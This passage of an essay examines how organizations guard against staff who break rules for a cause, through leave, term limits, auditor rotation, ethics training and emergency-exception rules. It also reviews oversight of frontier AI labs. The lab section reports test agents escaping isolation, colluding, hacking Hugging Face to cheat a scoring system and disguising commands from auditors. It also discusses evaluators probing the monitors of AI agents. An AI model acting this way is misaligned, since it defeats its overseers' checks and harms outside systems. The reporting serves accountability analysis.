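| Median time before detection | 8 months | 12 months |

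These figures do not show that leave halves losses, because organizations that enforce it probably have other controls too and tend to be bigger. The policy was in place at 32 percent of organizations with at least 100 employees, compared with 8 percent of smaller ones. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. Even employee support programs, whose main purpose is not to catch thieves, were associated with a 36 percent lower median loss. Good management in general could explain much of the pattern.

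Another problem is that ACFE asked each examiner for the largest fraud they had recently investigated, so the survey leaves out undetected frauds and organizations that had none. If enforced leave exposes small thefts that would have stayed hidden, some of those thefts enter the sample and lower the median loss, even if large thefts are as common as before. Exposing small thefts would still be a benefit, but it is different from reducing the loss from each fraud.

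The survey also lists refusal to take vacations as a warning sign. The median loss in cases with that sign was $250,000, compared with $104,000 overall. The sign is harder to interpret in a mission-driven organization, because many honest people skip their holidays out of dedication. If leave is compulsory for everyone in a sensitive post, managers don't have to guess why someone isn't taking it.

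### What leave exposes and what it misses

Enforced leave is more likely to expose misconduct that takes continuing work to hide. For example, if a researcher hides a failed safety test because disclosure might end a valuable project, leave is less likely to reveal it when the concealment needs no upkeep.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher who is hiding a failed test takes two weeks of enforced leave in June. In one version, software rebuilds the team's results page from the raw logs every Sunday night, so the researcher has to delete the failed test each Monday before the team meets. In the other, the researcher left the result out of a report to a regulator in March and has not had to do anything since.

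| | Weekly deletion | One omission in March |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep needed | A deletion every Monday | None |
| What happens during the leave | The failed test appears on two Mondays | Nothing |
| What the stand-in sees | A result nobody has mentioned | Routine work, with no reason to open old logs |
| What would expose it | The leave itself | An audit that compares the logs with the report |

A badly run absence could fail to expose even the weekly deletion. The researcher could delete the entry remotely, ask a friend on the team to do it, or take short breaks that never include a Monday. If the software rebuilt the page only once a month, a two-week absence on random dates would include the rebuild about 47 percent of the time (14 ÷ 30). If the researcher chose the dates, the absence might never include it. Someone else should therefore check that the absence covers each recurring task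 at least once.

Enforced leave is likely to be less effective against misconduct for a cause than against theft. An embezzler may have to keep the accounts balanced for years, so an absence can expose the theft. Mission-justified misconduct is often a one-time act or omission, and a false statement to a court or regulator usually needs no upkeep. An organization can make a two-week leave more useful by having the stand-in compare a few of the absent employee's old reports with the original records while that employee can't interfere.

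### Limits on terms

A term limit guarantees a successor, but it also removes the hope of keeping the post. Brazil's mayors may serve only two terms in a row. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used audits of towns chosen by lottery to compare mayors who could run again with mayors who could not, and found that those who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less. Whether a mayor was in a last term was not random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as experience.

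The likely explanation is that a mayor in a final term, unlike one in a first term, can't lose the next election for getting caught. The Indonesian road audits fit this, since they had the most effect where the village head would soon face reelection. Other penalties can partly substitute for the threat of losing an election, as fear of prosecution seems to have done for Brazil's final-term mayors after an audit.

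Whether a term limit helps therefore depends partly on who decides on renewal. Voters lose money when a mayor steals, so a mayor who wants to be re-elected has a reason not to. But if a chief executive decides which directors get another term, a director who wants one has a reason to go along with the chief executive. A single long term with no renewal, perhaps six years, would remove that reason.

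Beasley's comparison of honest and fraudulent companies showed that long service is not a bad sign in itself. Research by Khanna and colleagues suggests that a greater danger is a board whose members all arrived under the current chief executive. If a chief executive stays for 12 years and directors may serve for only six, everyone who was on the board when the chief executive arrived will have left by the end of the sixth year. Limiting only the directors' terms could therefore weaken the board. A board that limits directors' terms should also limit the chief executive's tenure, or at least keep the chief executive out of choosing new directors.

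When overseers serve fixed terms, the people under scrutiny also know how long they have to wait for an overseer to leave. The CIA, for example, left Senator Graham's questions unanswered when he was about to leave the intelligence committee. Staggered terms help, as does a rule that passes every unanswered request to the next person in the role.

The case for limiting ordinary staff's terms is weak. ACFE reports a median loss of $200,000 when the fraudster had worked for the organization for more than ten years, and $50,000 when they had been there less than a year. But long-serving employees are often more senior and have had more time to steal, and most of them do not steal.

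### Changing the audit firm

Replacing an auditor does little good if the audited organization picks the next one. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not prevent false pollution readings, because a strict auditor would still have lost clients and a lenient one could have moved to another plant.

The frauds that surfaced after Arthur Andersen's collapse show that changing auditors can expose fraud. But the case probably overstates the benefit of routine rotation, because Andersen's replacements were more afraid of missing a fraud than auditors would be after a routine change of firm. Some of Andersen's clients also kept the same audit partner at a new firm, so a rotation rule should cover individuals as well as firms.

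A new auditor also needs time to learn how an organization works, and may miss things in the first year that the previous one would have noticed. Changing firms about every five years, with the independent directors choosing the replacement, seems a reasonable compromise, but no study covered here tested that interval.

### Lost expertise and the removal of critics

An organization loses some knowledge each time it moves someone to a new post. In technical work the loss can be serious, because a successor who doesn't understand a safety test can't tell whether someone has misreported it. Abbink points out that officials who rotate also need broader training and may need higher pay, costs that the laboratory game left out. A small team may have nobody able to cover a post even for two weeks.

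Transferring a supervisor can also weaken a working check. At Rampart, a captain had insisted on keeping the anti-gang unit close, and the unit moved away from most supervisors only after that captain transferred out.

Rotation also gives managers a respectable way to get rid of critics, since they can move an inconvenient safety reviewer to another project and call it routine. The best protection is to schedule moves before anyone knows who will have raised concerns. Moving someone early should require approval from an independent director, who should ask whether that person has recently objected to anything. The director should be just as suspicious when a manager wants to exempt a favorite from a scheduled move.

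### When the successor shares the cause

Rotation within a close-knit group adds little if the successor would approve of what they find. Suppose, using invented figures, that anyone who takes over the researcher's post has a 50 percent chance of noticing the missing test, and that an insider who notices reports it 20 percent of the time and an outsider 80 percent. Overall, an insider would then report the missing test 10 percent of the time and an outsider 40 percent.

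| Who takes over | Chance that someone reports the omission |
|---|---|
| One insider | 10% |
| Three insiders in turn, deciding separately | 27% |
| Three insiders in turn, who would all make the same choice | 17.5% |
| One outsider | 40% |

One outsider is more likely to get the omission reported than three insiders in a row, and the advantage grows if the insiders think alike. Rotating insiders mostly gives more people a chance to notice the omission, which does not help much when they won't report it.

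Rotating staff within a group helps least when colleagues already know about the misconduct and accept it, or when the person leaving chooses and trains the replacement. It can still expose misconduct that someone is hiding from colleagues who would object. It can also expose honest mistakes and ordinary theft, which people who share a cause usually don't want to cover up.

An organization that can rotate only a few staff should choose those whose work an outsider can take over. For example, an accountant from another firm can handle payments for two weeks, and a tester on loan from a university can repeat last quarter's safety tests from the raw logs. If only insiders understand the work, the stand-in should report findings to an independent director rather than to the manager they share with the person on leave.

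## Setting rules, training and sanctions

Audits and rotation bring in another person to look at the records, while rules, training and penalties are meant to change what staff decide to do and what their colleagues will tolerate. Most large US companies have an ethics program that combines all three, partly because federal sentencing guidelines have, since 1991, offered lighter penalties to convicted companies whose programs work. *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017) reports that many regulators suspect too many of these programs exist only on paper.

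### Why a code can fail

In 2003 the organizational researchers Ann Tenbrunsel, Kristin Smith-Crowe and Elizabeth Umphress described what they called an organization's ethical infrastructure. It includes formal systems, such as codes, training, monitoring and sanctions, and informal ones, such as how colleagues behave, whom they shun and who gets promoted. Both operate within a climate, which is the staff's shared sense of what the organization expects. Staff interpret the formal rules in light of the informal systems and the climate, so a code that contradicts daily practice mostly teaches them that management is not serious about the code.

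If a nonprofit's code requires honest reporting but promotions go to people whose projects never report a failure, staff will treat the promotions as the real standard. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey report *Accountability* (2024) finds that 30 percent of employees think their supervisor will overlook unethical conduct that achieves work goals. Treviño and colleagues add that where bad practice is normal, going along with it can feel morally necessary to insiders. Top managers are often the last to learn of such practices.

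Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions*, tested such contradictions on 374 US managers. Each read about Alex, a new manager who had received an expensive phone from a would-be supplier, and rated how likely Alex was to keep it, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The researchers randomly varied whether Alex's peers returned or kept such gifts, whether the code was clear or vague about gifts, and whether violations led to possible dismissal or only to a warning and training.

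| Code and penalty | Peers return gifts | Peers keep gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear code, strong penalty | 1.93 | 4.27 |
| Clear code, weak penalty | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Vague code, weak penalty | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| Vague code, strong penalty | 1.75 | 5.59 |

The peers' behavior mattered far more than the rules. When peers kept gifts, a clear code with a strong penalty helped somewhat, but a clear code with a weak penalty did about as badly as a vague one. Koetz and Hudson also conclude that strong penalties backfire when the code is vague. This is plausible because harsh threats seem empty when nobody carries them out, but the supporting difference (5.59 versus 5.18) is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The managers were also guessing what an imaginary person would do about a phone, a very different decision from hiding a test result to save lives.

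*The Ethics "Fix"* (Smith-Crowe, Tenbrunsel and colleagues, 2015), a survey of real workplaces, points the same way. It found that formal systems were more effective where there was strong informal pressure to do wrong. According to Ethical Systems' summary, the sample was 974 employees of for-profit organizations, and formal systems predicted less deception only under such pressure. This is a correlation, but it is mildly encouraging for mission-driven organizations, where the pressure to get results can be intense. It is also a reason to ask staff anonymously what pressure they face before writing another policy.

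### What ethics programs and training achieve

*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that having a code of ethics explained only a very small share of the unethical behavior that employees observed. The share rose to 32 percent when the analysis also included the code's content, how managers communicated it and whether they embedded it in the organization.

A later survey by the same researcher, of 5,065 employees of US companies, compared nine parts of ethics programs. Employees observed less misconduct at companies that had more of these parts. Accountability policies had the strongest link to less misconduct. Codes, training, monitoring and investigation also had direct links, while ethics officers, reporting channels and incentives had only indirect ones. Screening people before hiring them had no link, which should concern organizations that rely on recruiting people with good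 values.

The survey can't show that the programs caused the difference. Well-run companies probably adopt more of these measures and also have less misconduct, and employees who like their employer may answer both sets of questions too favorably. The recommended order for adopting these measures, starting with a code and then training, has the same weakness.

The evidence on training is better because the US licensing exam for investment advisers changed in 2010. The share of questions on rules and ethics fell from 80 percent to 50 percent, and technical material replaced them. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had taken the version with more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely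 to leave employers involved in scandals, and such departures predicted future scandals.

*Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a university news article by Roddel, reports that the difference extended to obvious offenses such as fraud and theft, so the advisers had learned more than obscure rules. But people who had already committed misconduct, or had spent several years in the industry, responded least or not at all. Training therefore seems most useful before someone has absorbed a group's habits. A mission-driven organization should give it in the first weeks and test people on it. These advisers had to study to get a license, so the results may not apply to an annual hour of slides.

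Police training has some support from a randomized trial in Ghana. *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a course that encouraged officers to see themselves as "Agents of Change". Twenty months later, trained officers expressed better values and attitudes toward citizens, and cheated less in a game played for money. The follow-up was unusually long, but a game is a weak substitute for conduct on duty. Appealing to identity in this way would also be risky in an organization whose staff already feel chosen for a great purpose, unless the identity includes honesty toward outsiders.

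Boards should be suspicious of inexpensive remedies such as honesty pledges, and should not count a pledge as a check on misconduct. A 2012 paper reported that people lied less on a form if they signed an honesty pledge at the top rather than at the bottom. Its evidence included mileage reports from thousands of car insurance customers. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they had failed to replicate the effect. In 2021 outside researchers showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. By then organizations had spent years moving signature lines on their forms.

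### When a penalty becomes a price

Weak enforcement can be worse than none. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports an experiment in which participants acted as factory managers deciding whether to honor an industry agreement to cut pollution. They cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and fines than under no system. The likely reason is that participants who faced fines tended to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, and a small, unlikely fine was cheap.

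Someone acting for a cause may never switch to treating the decision as a business one, because they see the breach itself as the ethical choice. They could see a fine as the price of doing good, and even feel honorable paying it. No study covered here tests this, but it fits the earlier calculation in which no realistic penalty outweighed 100 lives.

Other people still learn from penalties whether a rule is enforced. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports an experiment in which misconduct spread quickly when a reporting system was missing or unused. When punishment was severe and certain, participants reported wrongdoing and misconduct fell substantially. A small organization can rarely impose severe penalties, but it can make its response certain. It could remove the offender's authority to sign off reports and suspend the project, as it would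 after a bad audit.

The response to misconduct must apply to senior people too. ECI found that employees were more likely to expect consequences for ordinary staff than for managers. If a founder breaks a rule and keeps full authority while a junior analyst is fired for a lesser violation, staff will quickly learn that enforcement depends on seniority.

### Training colleagues to step in

Since peers have so much influence, some police departments train officers to stop one another's misconduct. New Orleans introduced a program called EPIC (Ethical Policing Is Courageous) in 2016, while under a consent decree. It drew on the psychologist Ervin Staub's work on why bystanders stay passive. Its successor, ABLE (Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement), has run from Georgetown University's law school since 2020 and spread to hundreds of agencies.

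The courses cover why people hesitate to intervene: they are unsure what they are seeing, they defer to rank, they fear exclusion, or they assume someone else will act. Officers then rehearse stepping in, starting with a quiet question and moving to a direct challenge and, if necessary, physically stopping a colleague. They also practice accepting an intervention gracefully. Instructors present intervening as loyalty, since a partner who stops you from hitting a handcuffed suspect may have saved your career. This cleverly addresses the feeling that reporting a colleague is a betrayal.

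Rehearsal matters because a written duty to intervene may not be enough. The Minneapolis police had one in 2020 when Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck. Thomas Lane, a new officer, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Chauvin, who was far more senior, refused, and Lane did not press further.

Evaluators have mostly measured what officers think of the training and how willing they say they are to intervene. Serious uses of force fell in New Orleans during its reforms, but the department was also changing its supervision and force policy, so the decline does not show that EPIC caused it. No study covered here shows that trained officers stop more misconduct than untrained ones. Prevented misconduct is hard to count because a successful intervention leaves no incident to record. Researchers could assign the training at random and later stage an exercise in which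 an actor playing a senior colleague proposes something improper.

Intervention training also assumes that the bystander thinks the act is wrong, which is more likely with a beating than with a failed test left out of a report. The Sydney officers who considered planting evidence necessary would not have stopped one another. However, office colleagues have days rather than seconds to intervene, and a new employee can practice asking, "Who outside this team has agreed to leave that out?"

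### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

A fixed rule, sometimes called a bright line, takes a decision away from the person facing an emergency at the moment when their reasoning is least reliable. That person usually already wants to act, is short of time, and has friends who agree. The rule also gives a junior colleague something to point to when refusing. People who expect to face emergencies often dislike fixed rules and would rather judge each case on its merits, because a rule written in calm times may forbid the one act that would prevent a disaster.

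In a true emergency, though, an aid worker may have to share a confidential address at once to stop a killing. If a rule forbids even this, people will lose respect for it, and someone will break it anyway.

How much freedom staff should have to break rules depends on how often they mistake an ordinary problem for an emergency. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff are tempted to break a rule on 1,000 occasions, of which five are true emergencies. They recognize all five, but also mistake 50 of the other 995 for emergencies. If they must first get approval from an outsider, who also makes mistakes, the outsider approves four of the five true emergencies and five of the 50 mistaken ones.

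| Who decides | True emergencies acted on | Mistaken breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the rule has no exceptions | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| The person who wants to act | 5 of 5 | 50 |
| An outsider | 4 of 5 | 5 |

Personal judgment does better than the absolute rule only if missing an emergency does more than ten times as much harm as a mistaken breach (50 ÷ 5). The outsider does better than the absolute rule if that ratio is above 1.25 (5 ÷ 4). Personal judgment does better than the outsider only if the ratio is above 45, because it catches one more emergency but leads to 45 more mistaken breaches.

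If an emergency could kill millions of people, a mistaken breach of the rules can be catastrophic too, for instance if a regulator approves a dangerous system because someone hid a failed test. A believer who puts the ratio in the millions leaves out this harm, because they compare the deaths in an emergency with only some embarrassment from a broken rule.

### An exception that someone else decides

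A workable compromise is to keep the rule fixed for the person who wants to break it, let someone else grant an exception, and have a third person review the exception afterwards. US surveillance law has a version of this. The attorney general may approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence.

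The review has to take place, and the reviewers have to check the facts themselves. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that interrogators had no authority to use physical force, but that an interrogator who used it to stop an imminent attack might plead necessity if prosecuted. Prosecutors have rarely brought such a case, so courts have seldom tested the claim. The CIA's legal approvals were weak because the lawyers relied on facts supplied by the people seeking approval.

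For a nonprofit with at least three socially independent directors, the rule might read as follows.

1. Nobody may give false or knowingly misleading information to a court, regulator, auditor, funder or the board, destroy records to hide misconduct, or retaliate against someone for raising a concern. These rules have no exceptions.
2. Anyone who believes an emergency requires breaking another internal rule must ask the independent director on call before acting. If that director does not answer within an hour, they must ask the deputy, who is also an independent director. If neither answers, the rule stands, unless someone is in immediate physical danger.
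3. The director may agree only if the act is lawful, serious harm is likely before the board can meet, and no step within the rules would prevent it. The director must hear from at least one person who opposes the request or has no stake in it.
4. The director records the reasons and the predicted harm in writing. The exception ends after 72 hours, and only the full board can renew it.
5. Within 14 days, an independent director who had no part in the decision compares the prediction with what happened and reports to the board.
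6. Acting without permission is a breach even if it turns out well, except in the case of immediate danger in clause 2. Anyone who does so must report it within a day. Nobody may be punished for refusing to take part.

The time limits are guesses that each organization should adjust. The rules in clause 1 are absolute because an emergency hardly ever strengthens the case for breaking them. For example, a person who can't reveal something to a regulator can usually decline to answer and call a lawyer instead of lying. Clause 3 covers only lawful acts because a board can waive its own policies but not the law. Someone who breaks the law in what they sincerely believe is an emergency should disclose the act at once and let a court judge the claim.

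The board should also count requests for exceptions. Several approvals in a year suggest that the rule is badly drafted or that the directors on call have stopped refusing requests. If there were no requests, a director should ask staff whether that is because they had no emergencies or because they have stopped asking for exceptions.

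## What frontier AI labs have: boards and outside evaluators

A frontier lab can be worth more than a trillion dollars, and its models can damage other companies' systems, so people well outside the lab have a stake in whether its checks work. Most of the labs' checks are new, and some are still only promises with deadlines.

### Conviction or commercial pressure

Labs share several features with the organizations in which mission-justified misconduct has gone unchecked. Many of their leaders think the stakes are enormous. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks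 to humanity". Much of the work is secret, often for good reasons. Each lab can also argue that if it holds back, a less careful rival will build the same systems. That argument is as hard to test as the claim that a program prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what the rival would have done.

None of this shows that a lab has broken a rule to serve its mission, and financial motives may better explain the labs' conduct. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies in that position have financial reasons to release products quickly and play down bad results. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rush to release products would explain that as well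 as devotion to the mission would. Meta, which was not founded to make AI safe, has disclosed a similar testing incident.

Some evidence points the other way. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share offering until it could make "confident safety decisions". These steps cost money, though they also protect a company's reputation.

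Commercial pressure probably explains most everyday decisions better than belief in the mission does, because every lab faces it. But the two motives are hard to separate when they lead to the same decision. A lab that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safe also earns more by staying there. The difference matters most for penalties, which are less likely to deter someone who believes in the mission. An outsider who can see the evidence and stop the project is useful whatever the motive.

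### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote. On November 17 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he resigned.

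The decision lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

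The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but had not secured the cooperation they needed to make the dismissal last. Toner later said they had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to fight back. As a result, they had no permanent successor ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. They also gave staff no specific examples of what Altman had done. Toner later gave some, including the claim that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

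The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. It found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, and noted that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

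The episode shows that staff and investors can overrule a board that has every formal power, though it doesn't establish that Altman did anything wrong. A lab's directors should therefore always have a successor in mind. Before they act, they should have an outside lawyer assemble evidence they can show to staff.

### OpenAI's oversight since the restructuring

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release.

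This is a real power to refuse, and few other companies have anything like it. Its weak point is that when the restructuring took effect, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board. The main exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who may attend the company's board meetings but does not vote. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever turned management down.

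### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose much of its board. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, and under the original terms its share of the seats grew in stages to a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic picked the first trustees.

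The trustees cannot run the company or veto a release themselves; they can only elect directors who might. The original terms also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This override protects the company from trustees who abuse their position, but it also weakens the Trust as a check when shareholders are united against it.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a base offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Now that the shares have a public price, staff and investors would lose money immediately and visibly if the Trust's directors delayed a product. OpenAI's employees had a similar financial interest in 2023. One advantage of listing is that a public company has to disclose changes to its board.

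The Trust's current strength depends on details such as the size of the majority that can override it, whether the founders' shares carry extra votes, and when trustees can remove a director. Donors and journalists can look for these details in the company's registration statement, which is on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

### The White House accord

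On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure problems get fixed.

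The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have now agreed to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and "aim" to convene the independent board committee by the same date.

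The order of these steps is a problem because the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. The companies will write those standards themselves. Each company will also choose its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform there. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments do not settle what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

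Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. A government task force led by the director of national intelligence is following up, and told the companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The government also has ties to the companies it oversees. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president.

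Some binding rules exist. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The maximum fine is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies should bring in qualified outside evaluators for most new frontier models. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, a power that no outside evaluator in the United States has.

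### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In May 2026, it publicly criticized Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026).

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not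 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check whether it described the underlying data accurately. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

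By November the terms had changed. METR could draw on extensive non-public data, and Anthropic could redact findings, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

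The reviewers with less access thus published everything they wrote, while those with more access had to leave out much of their best evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, so its independence matters more than before. The omissions don't necessarily imply bad faith, because deeper access reveals more that is worth protecting.

METR does not take payment from the companies for its assessments, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in six months. METR is less independent socially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR's published disagreements are evidence against the charge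 that it simply does what Anthropic wants, but they cannot show what it might have written without those ties.

An outside review can help even before the reviewers start work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were later assembling material for METR, the outside reviewer, when they discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

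### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to message each other through a shared software store. About 700 then helped hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

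OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

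OpenAI chose the dates and questions. The scope excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. But when METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and provided more transcripts.

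The evaluators saw only one transcript from before July 6 and had to accept OpenAI's word that no critical step was missing. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The disguises were small in scale, but they undermine the assumption behind most audits that whoever is being examined has not altered the records. Anyone auditing AI agents should ask for a log that the agents cannot write to.

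METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that no rule about fees would remove. It depends on companies voluntarily giving it access, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outside evaluators. They wrote that this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The Gujarat auditors faced a stronger form of the same pressure.

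An investigation that the company could not refuse would remove much of that pressure. METR had proposed a step toward this in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and subject the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The arrangement began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

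Evaluators who are present every day can notice things that never reach a risk report, but short visits have already been useful too. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which outsiders tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside each company and found new weaknesses in both.

The comparison with banking is less convincing. A bank supervisor works for a government that can penalize the bank, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Working alongside the lab's staff may also erode an evaluation team's independence, so its members should rotate. And a lab could cite the evaluators' presence as proof of safety, much as the presence of medical staff satisfied a condition for continuing the CIA's interrogations. Evaluators can reduce that risk by publishing a list of what they have not examined.

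In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says its evaluators should have relevant expertise, be financially independent, and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic should explain how the partnership fits this standard, although the partnership doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient.

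In November, Amodei proposed requiring such arrangements by law. His proposal included risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. It would answer the main objection to voluntary access if the government could use that power in practice. Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

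Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, points out that auditors also lack a standard to apply, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the existing tests. Cotra argues that until better methods exist, companies should publish the evidence itself so that others can dispute it, but the November redactions show how difficult that will be.

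### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | What access | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Internal, through the company | OpenAI | The committee |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Mainly through the directors they elect | Anthropic | The directors, not the trustees |
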